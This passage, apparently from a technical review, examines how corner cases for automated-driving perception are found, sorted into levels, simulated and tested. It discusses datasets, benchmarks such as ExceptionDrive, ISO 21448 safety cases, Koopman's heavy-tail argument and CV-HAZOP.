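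Li and colleagues report that their automatic search for CODA cut human labelling effort by nearly 90%. A search can save that much work and still return mostly ordinary images. Suppose 100 frames in an archive of a million show an unknown animal, and a detector catches 95 of them while also flagging 5% of the ordinary frames. Reviewers would look at about 50,000 frames instead of a million, but only about one in 530 would show an unknown animal.

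Bogdoll and colleagues suggest searching for corner cases while the cars are still driving. A vehicle in the fleet would start recording whenever it met a situation that matched a machine-readable description of a corner case. This would save storage, but the trigger could use only what the car's own software recognises. If that software labels a wheelchair user as an ordinary pedestrian, a trigger for wheelchairs won't start the recording.

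A vision-language model can search for a typed description, such as "a person in a wheelchair crossing at night", or tag each clip. It works from the images, so it can find rainy clips even if nobody mentioned rain in the notes. But for categories this rare, false alarms can still outnumber the correct matches.

In the 2026 tests on nuReasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro got about a quarter of the questions about motion wrong. The questions were about clips that people had already selected as unusual, so this figure isn't an error rate for tagging.

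Missed clips are harder to measure than false alarms, because reviewers normally see only what the search returns. Checking 1,000 rejected clips at random wouldn't help much if only one in 10,000 contains a wheelchair. A team could instead hide staged recordings in the archive and count how many the search finds, although staged clips may be easier to find than real ones.

### Driving by what the network sees

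In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) looked for corner cases by having a person drive using the output of a segmentation network. Two people sit at separate steering wheels that control the same car in the driving simulator CARLA. One sees only the segmentation map, the speed and the current traffic light. The other sees the normal image and intervenes, like a driving instructor, if a situation becomes dangerous. An intervention ends the drive, and the program saves the last three seconds as 30 frames.

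To produce more mistakes, the researchers stopped training the network early, after five passes through the data. It could still recognise the road and nearby road users but recognised distant objects poorly. The second driver had to intervene every 3.34 km on average. The researchers compare this with about 67,600 km per accident for real automated vehicles, but an intervention isn't an accident, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much time the method saves.

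The drivers also learned to correct for the network's errors. When part of the road briefly appeared as a vehicle or pedestrian, they ignored it because earlier frames had shown nothing there. This made the driving smoother, but it probably hid some errors that would have made an automated car brake.

The researchers chose 50 corner cases involving pedestrians and swapped the resulting 1,500 frames for the same number of ordinary training frames. These frames contained many pedestrians, which could have improved the results on their own, so the researchers also built a training set with a similar number of pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. They trained the network fully on each set and tested it on 21 new corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes. The table gives averages over five experiments, with IoU and mIoU in per cent:

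| Training data | Pedestrian pixels per scene | Pedestrian IoU, corner cases | mIoU, corner cases | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes | mIoU, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,584 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| More pedestrians | 6,101 | 54.0 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 75.5 |
| Corner cases | 6,216 | 56.8 | 71.7 | 53.8 | 75.2 |

Corner cases raised the pedestrian IoU on the critical test by 10.8 points, but just adding pedestrians raised it by 8. The corner cases themselves therefore seem to add about three points for pedestrians in dangerous scenes and lose about two in ordinary ones. According to the paper's text, adding pedestrians had no positive effect on the IoU for that class, and corner cases brought a gain of 2.19%. Both statements match the mIoU column rather than the one for pedestrian IoU.

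In a second round of driving, the drivers didn't know which training data each network had used. They recorded 13 corner cases in 121 km with the original version, 21 in 163 km with the version trained on more pedestrians, and 11 in 153 km with the version trained on corner cases. The average distance to a corner case was 7.7, 7.5 and 13.8 km, respectively. The counts are small, so the apparent improvement is uncertain. If the last two versions were equally good and interventions happened at random, a gap at least this large between them would occur about 15% of the time.

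Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023), in *survAIval*, used the same equipment to study domain shifts. They measured how long a network trained on sunny days lasted in rain, fog and darkness during drives of up to 600 seconds. They then compared networks retrained for one condition with a single network trained on all the conditions.

Some drives end without a corner case, for example because the time runs out or the second driver intervenes out of boredom. The researchers handle these with a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

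share of drives still free of corner cases = product of (n − d)/n over all times at which a corner case occurs

Here n is the number of drives still running just before that time, and d is the number that then end in a corner case. Suppose one of ten drives ends in a corner case after 100 seconds, the driver stops another after 200 seconds for an unrelated reason, and a third ends in a corner case after 300 seconds. The estimate is then 9/10 × 7/8, or about 79%. The drive that stopped after 200 seconds counts in n until it stops, but never in d.

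Kowol and colleagues conclude that networks specialised for one condition can significantly improve performance and efficiency. A car using them would first have to recognise the condition, so it would need a reliable detector for the domain level.

The human-driver method doesn't use the levels to choose data. The researchers assign its results to the method layer because an intervention shows that the network has failed, regardless of what is on the street. Annotators could add the other levels afterwards to see whether the failures cluster at one of them.

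### Which levels have data

*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, the 2023 survey whose overview Kowol reproduces in his thesis, lists 16 datasets published between 2016 and 2022. All of them label anomalies at the object level, and only five contain video sequences. The survey's criteria partly explain this, because they asked for anomaly labels on pixels or points, while a demonstration or a dangerous scenario needs labels for whole frames or time spans. Other sources fill some of the gaps:

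| Level | Data available | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 3,390 images with drops on the windscreen in *Raindrops on Windshield*; simulated faults | Labelled overexposure |
| Domain | 4,006 images in ACDC; context labels for about 80,000 images in BDD100K | Several bad conditions at once |
| Object | The 16 datasets in the survey | Unknown objects that move |
| Scene | About 630 edited images of blocked lanes in *ExceptionDrive* | Real images of misplaced objects; unusual numbers of objects |
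| Scenario | 4,021 segments in WOD-E2E; 20,000 clips in *nuReasoning* | Labels for risky, novel and anomalous scenarios |

There is almost no data at the scene level. The scenario level has plenty of video, but each company would have to add the missing labels itself, based on its own training data. Even at the domain level, corner case data is scarce compared with ordinary data. Sakaridis and colleagues note that daytime images in clear weather dominate most large driving datasets.

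The object level also has less corner case data than the image counts suggest. The largest of the 16 datasets, Vistas-NP, has 11,167 images, more than 40% of the total. Its creators left four known classes out of the training data and then treated them as anomalies. BDD-Anomaly does the same with trains and motorcycles. This is an easy way to test a detector, but it adds no recordings of unusual objects.

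### Quotas and easy examples

A company might respond to these gaps by setting a quota of 100 recordings for each of the nine subtypes. A program could add dead pixels to 100 old recordings in minutes, and a crew could film the same inflatable bear 100 times on one closed street. The company would meet both quotas but learn little about how its system handles animals.

Existing datasets show milder versions of this problem. For CARLA-WildLife, a synthetic dataset, Kowol and his co-authors placed 18 types of object on simulated roads, including wolves, canoes and bags. They chose objects that could be dangerous on a road, but were limited to those available as free 3D models in an online marketplace. Counting frames also makes such datasets look far more varied than they are. The 1,210 frames in CARLA-WildLife come from only 26 video sequences, and the 1,500 corner case frames in *A-Eye* show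 50 events.

Quotas would work better if they counted separate events, places and objects. Schmidt and colleagues stress that a perception system's performance depends on what its dataset represents, and a team could use their feature distances for detecting corner cases to check whether a new recording adds anything. If the hundredth recording of a bear has nearly the same features as the first 99, the money is probably better spent on something else. Categories are still useful, because a search that only ranks the available images can't reveal that a kind of image is missing, such as wheelchairs in nuScenes. In a table of categories, the gap would appear as an empty row, which is easy to notice.

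### Levels, uncertainty or chance

If a team can label 1,000 more images, choosing them by level is worthwhile only if it improves the network more than choosing at random or picking those the network is most uncertain about. Tülleners and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't retrain their detector on the cases they found. Zendel (2022) reports in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* that adding data from WildDash2, a collection of difficult scenes, improved performance on visually challenging images, but more data of another kind might also have helped.

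The experiment in *A-Eye* comes closest to a controlled test, since it kept the size of the training set fixed and roughly matched the number of pedestrian pixels. It supports choosing dangerous scenes over ordinary ones. But a person selected those scenes by their own sense of danger rather than by corner case level, and none of the three training sets used the network's uncertainty.

Levels could help select data where uncertainty fails. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, U3HS gave lower average uncertainty for most images of Indian streets than for ordinary Cityscapes images. Selecting the most uncertain images would therefore have missed most of the Indian ones, but a team looking for domain shifts would have used feature distance and found them. Uncertainty may work better for small unknown objects. A team can also combine the two approaches, using a level to define where to search and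 uncertainty to rank the results. Bogdoll and colleagues mention an earlier project that applied active learning to weather-related corner cases in a similar way.

A fair comparison of selection methods would use one archive and one labelling budget. Researchers would select images at random, by uncertainty, by level, and by uncertainty within each level, then train the same network several times on each selection. If they also assembled the test set by level, it would favour the images selected by level, which could decide the outcome. They would therefore need to test on failures from real driving that nobody had sorted in advance.

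## Using the levels to design tests and support a safety case

A category such as "domain shift" is too broad to test directly. Engineers first have to choose an event, describe it precisely enough for a simulator or an image editor, and decide what the driving system must do to pass. Bogdoll and colleagues distinguish functional, logical and concrete scenarios by their level of detail. A functional scenario is written in plain words, such as "the car drives into fog". A logical scenario gives a range for each value, such as a speed of 50 to 100 km/h and a visibility of 20 to 200 metres. A concrete scenario fixes the values, such as 80 km/h and 30 metres, so that a simulator can run it.

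### From a script to a simulated drive

The 2022 ontology automates much of this work. An ontology consists of classes such as "vehicle" or "weather", individuals that belong to those classes, and properties that link them. Bogdoll and colleagues' master ontology has 100 classes. Some describe the taxonomy's levels, and the others come from OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for traffic scenarios. It also has 67 ready-made individuals, including a car with cameras and some default weather.

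One of their scenarios, in which a car suddenly enters dense fog, goes through four steps:

1. A person writes a short script that sets the car's starting position and speed, the initial weather, and the distance the car travels before the fog appears.
2. A program turns the script into an ontology for this scenario. It has 94 individuals, the 67 ready-made ones and 27 new ones.
3. A second program converts this ontology into an OpenSCENARIO file.
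4. The simulator CARLA runs the file. The fog appears once the car has covered the set distance, and then the scenario ends.

Everything after the script is automatic, but a person still chooses the event and its values. The person also has to enter the corner case level, because the program doesn't work it out from the scenario.

The researchers made ten scenarios in this way, with at least one for every level. They drew on published examples, videos of real traffic and their own brainstorming. For the object level, a vending machine falls onto the road. The researchers had to choose from the objects already in CARLA because technical problems kept them from adding others. Simulating dead pixels required a separate, manually started script.

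The ten scenarios show that one format can describe every level and that a simulator can run the result. They aren't yet tests, because the paper describes neither a driving system under test nor a pass criterion. "No collision" would be a poor criterion for the fog scenario, since there is nothing in the car's way. A car that continued at 80 km/h with 30 metres of visibility would pass, although it needs 42 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². A better criterion would require the car to slow to about 65 km/h, so that it can stop within the distance it can see. To test perception alone, engineers could add a pedestrian and require the system to report them at a set distance.

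The program can also merge scenarios. In one example, a cyclist swerves in the opposite lane while a pedestrian runs in front of the car. The merged ontology has 122 individuals, which are the 67 ready-made ones plus the 27 and 28 that the two scenarios added. Merging puts both events in one file, but a designer still has to make sure they happen at the same time, or the car will meet two separate corner cases on one drive.

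### Counting combinations

A team that wants to test combinations soon has too many of them. In this invented plan, every test uses one option from each level:

| Level | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Clean lens, dead pixels, dirt, glare | 4 |
| Domain | Clear day, night, rain, snow, fog, unfamiliar country | 6 |
| Object | None, bear, kangaroo, sofa, mattress, tyre, wheelchair, person in costume | 8 |
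| Scene | Ordinary, fallen tree, bicycle lying on the road, crowd | 4 |
| Scenario | Ordinary driving, overtaking a cyclist, person behind a trailer, car cutting in, motorway entry | 5 |

There are 4 × 6 × 8 × 4 × 5 = 3,840 combinations. Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it requires only that every pair of options from different levels appears in at least one test. The eight objects and six domains form 48 pairs, and each test can contain only one of these pairs, so the team needs at least 48 tests, or 1.25% of the full number. Covering all the other pairs may take a few more.

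Pairwise testing assumes that no failure requires a combination of more than two options. Suppose the car avoids a mattress in daylight and at night, but hits it at night when another car cuts in. This failure depends on an object, a domain and a scenario, which can combine in 240 ways. A set of 48 tests covers 48 of these combinations, so it has a one in five chance of including the one that causes the failure. Covering all combinations of three options would take at least 240 tests.

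One option can also prevent another from having any effect. If glare makes the car stop at the start of the street, the car never reaches the trailer, and the person behind the trailer never steps out. The scenario file lists glare together with a hidden pedestrian, but the run didn't test that combination. The team should therefore count the events that occurred in each run, not the options in the scenario file.

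A single option may also cover a wide range of conditions. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment with obstacles in fog, one network raised more false alarms in light fog than in the densest fog. A team that tested only the densest fog, assuming it was the worst case, would have underestimated how often that network raises false alarms. Bogdoll and colleagues mention a method that combines tables of this kind with a search for values that make the system violate a requirement. Such a search could vary the fog density within each test.

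Timing is the hardest thing to put in the table. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that a list of features and values can create unusual combinations but can't describe corner cases that depend on a sequence of events. "Person behind a trailer" is a single option, but the outcome depends on whether the person steps out 12 or 40 metres ahead. Adding ten distances as a sixth group would bring the plan to 38,400 combinations and require at least 80 pairwise tests.

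### Real scenes with an added hazard

Simulated streets may look different enough from real ones to affect a network's performance. *ExceptionDrive*, published in September 2026, avoids part of this problem by editing real images. It defines 21 tasks in six families, such as sudden emergence, lane blockage and road-surface hazards. Pairing each task with each of the 850 original scenes gave 17,850 combinations. A vision-language model kept the 3,446 in which the hazard would fit the scene, and after editing, an automatic review kept 3,181. The researchers then checked 168 of these by hand and accepted 163. At that rate, about 95 of the edited scenes would be faulty, too few to change the main result.

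Each planner receives the original scene and the edited one, with the same navigation command and driving history, so a change in its path should come from the added hazard. The researchers mark a four-sided area on the ground that the car must stay out of. This may be the space a fallen object occupies, or the part of a junction where the car has to give way. The unsafe rate is the share of edited scenes in which the planned path enters this area. The main score also takes distance into account:

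score for one scene = 0 if the path enters the area; otherwise the smaller of 1 and (distance kept / distance required)

If the required distance is 1 metre and the path passes at half a metre, the score is 0.5. The table gives the average scores in per cent. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average score for only the scenes where the path stayed out of the area.

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Average score | Average score when the path stayed out |
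|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1 | 21.0 | 96 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9 | 19.6 | 93 |
| LightEMMA | 79.5 | 18.7 | 91 |
| VAD | 80.3 | 13.9 | 70 |
| AutoVLA | 81.9 | 10.4 | 57 |
| OmniDrive | 83.4 | 9.5 | 57 |
| DrivoR | 92.1 | 4.9 | 62 |

Most planners have similar unsafe rates, but AutoVLA and OmniDrive pass much closer to the hazards they don't hit. Impromptu VLA changed its path more than any other planner when the hazard appeared, yet it still entered the area in almost 79% of cases. Some planners evidently react to a hazard by moving too little or in the wrong direction.

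The main results don't include the unsafe rate for the original scenes, which is the figure most needed to interpret the others. If a planner's path crosses the marked area in 85% of the original scenes and 79% of the edited ones, adding the hazard has reduced crossings slightly. If both figures are 79%, the hazard may have had no effect on the planner, and its successes may only be scenes where its path already avoided the area. The paired design makes this comparison easy to calculate.

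Some hazards may also be too close for even a good driver to avoid, since the car keeps its recorded speed. A score for human drivers would help show how many are avoidable. The benchmark grades a planned path without letting the car drive it, so the planner can't correct the path a moment later. A path that avoids a hole by crossing the pavement could get full marks, because the score depends only on the marked area. The edits also leave the light and weather unchanged, so the benchmark doesn't cover the pixel and domain levels.

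In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, chose an acceptable action from five options in 51.9% of cases. When it was also given another model's written record of the hazard, it did so in 70.7%. The share of cases in which it was not cautious enough fell from 45.5% to 29.2%, which is a real improvement but still far too high to pass a safety test.

### Generated worlds

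Waymo (2026) describes a more flexible simulator, the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data during a simulated drive. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large, varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce data like that from its own lidar sensors. Waymo contrasts the resulting model with simulators that learn only from a company's own recordings, and reports that it can create situations Waymo's fleet has never encountered.

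Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, by changing the layout of the road and its users, or by writing a prompt. Waymo's examples cover four of the five levels, although the company doesn't use the taxonomy. They include a street of palm trees in snow (domain), an elephant (object), a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road (scene), and a driver approaching the car on the wrong side of the road (scenario). The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar data.

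Because the simulated world responds to the car, engineers can test caution as well as reactions. They could start the trailer scenario several seconds before the person appears and see whether slowing down prevents the collision. Xu and colleagues' test on Waymo recordings can't measure caution in this way because it starts after the hazard has become visible.

Waymo gives no figures on how closely the car's behaviour in these simulations matches its behaviour on real roads. It may have no real recording of an elephant to compare with the simulation. Genie 3 could learn from videos what an elephant looks like, but it has to generate the lidar data from what it learned about other objects. If a real elephant reflected less of the laser light than the simulated one, the car might detect it later on a real road than in the test.

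A simulated image can look impressive without predicting how a system will perform in real conditions. In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, a picture of ice laid over the image predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Waymo could check its model by regenerating rare events it has recorded from descriptions, then comparing how its car behaves in the recorded and generated versions. Until it publishes such a comparison, the model is more convincing as a way to find failures than as proof that the car has none. Engineers can investigate a simulated crash, but a simulated success is evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

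### The four areas of ISO 21448

Simulations and edited images can supply evidence for ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| Area | Scenarios | What a taxonomy can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A list of cases to test again after every change to the system |
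| 2 | Known, hazardous | Descriptions that let engineers reproduce a failure and test a remedy |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Categories and combinations to search |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Little, apart from a label once somebody finds them |

The grid resembles the two-by-two table of scenario types, but "known" here means known to engineers rather than contained in the training data. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) states that the overall goal is to reduce the number of known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

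Suppose a car brakes hard for the picture of a woman on a van, and nobody has noticed this yet. The scenario is in area 3. It moves to area 2 when a tester discovers it, and to area 1 once the engineers have fixed the problem and confirmed the fix. The team has to keep the test because the fault may return in a later version of the software.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies the same idea to simulation. A program runs a machine-readable layout and flags it as an area 3 scenario if the navigation system violates a safety limit. Engineers then treat the scenario as area 2 and try to move it to area 1. But the layouts represent already named conditions, such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages. The simulation therefore reveals unknown failures within known categories, which is probably the most a taxonomy can contribute to area 3.

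ISO (2022) calls something a "potential triggering condition" until engineers have established that it can set off a hazardous reaction. The term fits the entries in a taxonomy well, such as fog, bears and fallen trees. Engineers then test which of these affect a particular system, as one that causes trouble for one car may be harmless to another.

Some corner cases fall outside ISO 21448. Hardware faults such as dead pixels fall under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, while glare and rain can fall under ISO 21448. Heidecker and colleagues divide the pixel level into hardware and physical causes, which roughly matches the boundary between the two standards. The method layer also includes deliberately manipulated images, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard.

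The first edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is still current, but ISO started work on a working draft of the second on 3 July 2026. Two related documents deal more directly with automated driving. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes how to evaluate safety with scenarios, but only for motorways and similar roads. One of its annexes covers random testing within set limits as a way to find unknown critical scenarios. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing, testing and later monitoring cars that drive themselves under set conditions.

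### Three claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Safety cases have become more important since 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group responsible for the drafts said in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. German law took a different approach, at least in 2022, when Bogdoll and colleagues noted that manufacturers had to demonstrate safety with a catalogue of test scenarios.

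A manufacturer could use a corner case taxonomy to support any of three claims:

1. It tested every category.
2. The system passed the tests.
3. The remaining risk is low enough.

The first claim is easy to support, since one foggy drive is enough to cover the domain level. It can also be true whatever the test results are. For example, *ExceptionDrive* tested all six of its families, and every planner failed in most scenes.

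The second claim is stronger, but it depends on the criteria and the number of tests. Suppose a system hits the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 encounters with someone hidden behind a parked vehicle. If the tests are a random sample of such encounters, the system has a 98% chance of passing 20 in a row. In practice, engineers choose the tests, so the result may be even weaker evidence of what happens on the road.

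The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, because ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a list of passed tests contains neither. Suppose the same manufacturer sells its system in a suburb, where a car has ten encounters with hidden pedestrians per million kilometres, and in a city centre, where it has 10,000. The car would hit someone about once in 100 million kilometres in the suburb, and once in 100,000 kilometres in the city centre. If the limit is one such collision per million kilometres, the system is acceptable in the suburb but not in the city centre, although its test record is the same.

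To estimate the risk, the manufacturer needs to know how often each kind of situation occurs and how often the system fails in it:

expected harm per kilometre = sum over all categories of (encounters per kilometre × failure rate × average harm per failure) + harm from situations outside the categories

The levels can help organise the first term, as long as the manufacturer doesn't count a case such as a bear in fog under both the object and domain levels. Passing every test doesn't make this term zero, because the failure rate may be too low for the tests to reveal. The second term needs a separate estimate, since tests on the categories provide no information about anything outside them.

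A safety case also needs separate evidence about severity. *When and How Severely* (2026) shows how an argument might include it for a planner that receives noisy sensor data. It sets one limit on the noise in each driving scenario and another on the rate of severe errors. Two kinds of noise can cause the same average error in the planned path but differ in risk, because one causes many small errors and the other a few dangerous ones. Both would get the same result in a test with a pass mark based on average error. To turn these limits into a risk per kilometre, engineers would also have to measure how often such noise occurs on the road.

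According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires not only completed tests but also that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meet the acceptance criteria and that the manufacturer plan how it will monitor the system in use. This monitoring is partly meant to check whether the risk estimate at release was accurate. For example, if the manufacturer assumed ten encounters with hidden pedestrians per million kilometres and its cars record 200, the estimated risk from this category rises twentyfold, even if the system still passes every test.

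## Whether a taxonomy can cover corner cases nobody has imagined

A risk estimate based on categories needs a separate figure for harm from situations outside them. One objection to corner case taxonomies is that this remainder may be large and that sorting does nothing to reduce it. The argument runs as follows:

1. People fill the categories with examples they have thought of.
2. Some dangerous cases have occurred to nobody.
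3. Sorting examples adds no new ones.
4. Full categories are therefore no evidence that developers have covered what a car may meet.

Schmidt and colleagues write that the examples in the older schemes come from scenarios humans find difficult, and that defining scenarios in advance requires exact assumptions about an open world, which nobody can make. They conclude that sorting by example does not scale. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, calls edge cases the things developers didn't think of, and notes that simulators and closed test tracks can test only what somebody has thought of. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly criticize industry safety standards for focusing on specifically identified hazards although driverless cars operate in an open world.

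The conclusion resembles what software testers call the pesticide paradox. As Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) explain it, engineers who fix a program until it passes a set of tests have removed only the bugs those tests can find.

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* accepts some of this objection. It states that corner cases exist in an infinite number of examples, and it offers its list as a "playbook" for recording some of them. The objection therefore applies to anyone who treats a full table as proof of coverage, which the paper doesn't do. The objection's weakest step is the claim that sorting adds no new examples, and most replies dispute it.

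### The heavy tail

Koopman's main argument is that surprises on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many rare kinds of event that together they make up much of the risk, although each is very unlikely. His slides illustrate this with a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, meet about 1,000 surprises and fix each one. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise exist:

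| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met during testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than before, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) compares two cars that start with the same safety record but differ in how many kinds of surprise they could meet. For the car that could meet 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing improves that record by only 1%. The paper concludes that simply driving, failing and fixing might never make such a car acceptably safe.

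The numbers are only an illustration, and Koopman's slide title describing the real world as heavy-tailed ends with a question mark. The calculation also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 equal groups, and that fixing one kind fixes its whole group. After a billion miles, the developers would have met about 63% of the groups, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. Koopman accepts that generalising from recorded data to classes of unusual situations will help. A taxonomy can therefore reduce the heavy tail if a fix for one member of a category also works for the others.

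It isn't safe to assume that a taxonomy can cover corner cases nobody has imagined. A network that has learned to recognise bears may still miss sofas, although both are object-level corner cases. Retraining can even fail on the situation it targets. In a 2026 article, Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes such behaviour harder to correct.

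### A badly towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it. According to Silicon Republic's *Waymo issues software recall after two cars hit the same truck*, the pickup was at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck didn't stop after the first collision, and the second Waymo car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports minor damage and no injuries.

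Waymo described the defect more precisely in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, which it filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle whose rearmost wheels were turned sharply, which kept the vehicle at an angle to the tow truck instead of directly behind it. Since most pickups steer only with their front wheels, the pickup was presumably being towed backwards. Waymo updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January, and NHTSA (2024) reports that 444 were affected.

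The collision is easy to classify afterwards. The pickup was a known object in an unusual position, which makes it a contextual anomaly. The event was also an anomalous scenario if Waymo's training data contained no similar tow, or a risky scenario if it did. It also fits Bolte and colleagues' definition, because the pickup was a relevant object in a relevant location and the system did not predict its movement correctly.

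The taxonomy can classify the collision, but it is much less clear that any category would have suggested it beforehand. None of the examples in the 2021 playbook involves a towed vehicle. The closest is a small car parked at right angles, which seems to be pulling out. In both cases, the direction a vehicle faces is misleading about how it will move. Someone who noticed this in the parked car example might have thought of vehicles that are skidding, riding on a transporter or being towed backwards. But the paper classes the parked car as a novel scenario, which by definition adds no danger, and no category refers to the direction a vehicle faces.

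Someone could have imagined this case, since tow truck drivers have probably seen plenty of badly towed vehicles. The objection holds as long as the people who build and test the system haven't thought of a danger, which is easier to believe than that nobody has. This suggests an easy remedy, which is to ask tow truck drivers, road workers and school crossing guards about the strangest things they see. Koopman's examples of local knowledge include chairs that people leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, and students who run across a busy road from their buses just before classes start.

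Some later Waymo recalls involved hazards that almost any list would include:

- School buses: NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that could drive on before a stopped bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm.
- Floods: in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.
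- Roadworks: in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might drive into a motorway construction zone at speed, either because it did not recognise the zone or because it gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

These three recalls show that an obvious hazard can lead to a failure that is hard to foresee, though they can't show what share of failures involves familiar hazards. The school bus problem arose when the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus and should therefore move. Few people would have put that on a list, but repeated tests with stopped buses in different positions could have exposed it. A list of ordinary hazards can therefore help testers find failures that nobody imagined.

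### Categories that are open by definition

One reply to the objection is that some categories are broad enough to include cases nobody has imagined. The object level, for example, includes objects that nobody has invented yet. The categories for novel and anomalous scenarios are just as broad.

A taxonomy can easily have a place for every corner case, including those nobody has imagined. Even a scheme with only two categories, "familiar" and "everything else", would do so. An open category is useful only if it changes what developers do. The object level does this because it calls for a detector that reacts to anything unfamiliar, and for tests on objects that the detector's developers have not used as sample anomalies. But the protection then comes from the detector, and nobody can list all the members of an open category.

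The categories also leave gaps. Koopman compares two scenes with a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, so the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds a sign on a loose pole, and the car has to wait until the worker turns it to "slow". The person, pole and sign are all known objects in ordinary numbers, and none of them needs to be in an unusual place. Schmidt and colleagues say the scene level covers anything that breaks the expected patterns in a single image, which might include the worker, but neither of its two subtypes fits.

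### Combinations nobody has listed

Combining options from different levels can produce cases that nobody has written down, such as a snowy street with a mattress, a crowd and a car that cuts in. Sorting can therefore add examples, contrary to the claim that it adds none, because it supplies the options to combine. This also fits Koopman's point that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things.

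However, a combination can't contain anything missing from the options. A plan with "pickup", "tow truck" and "night" would produce many harmless tows in the dark. To produce the one in Phoenix, it would also need an option for the angle between the two vehicles, which somebody would have to think of. Most combinations would also remain untested.

### Guide words

A more promising answer comes from the chemical industry, where engineers have long used hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). They divide a plant into parts, list the parameters of each part, such as flow or pressure, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For each resulting deviation, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow", they ask what could cause it and what harm it could do.

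Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, applied this to computer vision. They modelled how information travels as light from a scene to a camera and then as data to an algorithm, and divided this path into seven parts: light sources, the medium (such as air), single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Together, these have 52 parameters. With 17 guide words, that makes 884 combinations, for example:

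| Parameter | Guide word | What it could mean | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of a light source | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Texture of an object | No | The surface is uniform | The algorithm can't match points between two images |
| Reflectance of objects | Close | A mirror is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes the reflection for a real scene |
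| Positions of objects | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses them with one another |

At least three researchers worked on each part, and each had to suggest at least one meaning for every combination before they compared results. A combination could have several meanings or none that made sense. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the analysis took nine experts a year and produced 947 entries.

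To try out the list, six experts applied it to stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant, 552 not applicable and 106 impossible to check from the images. They then searched three standard datasets for the relevant hazards:

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
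| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, street scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the street dataset lacked almost three quarters of the hazards. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor. Somebody may have thought of each hazard before, but the list still gave its users more than 200 specific hazards to look for that weren't in KITTI. As a follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) listed test cases that existing datasets still didn't cover.

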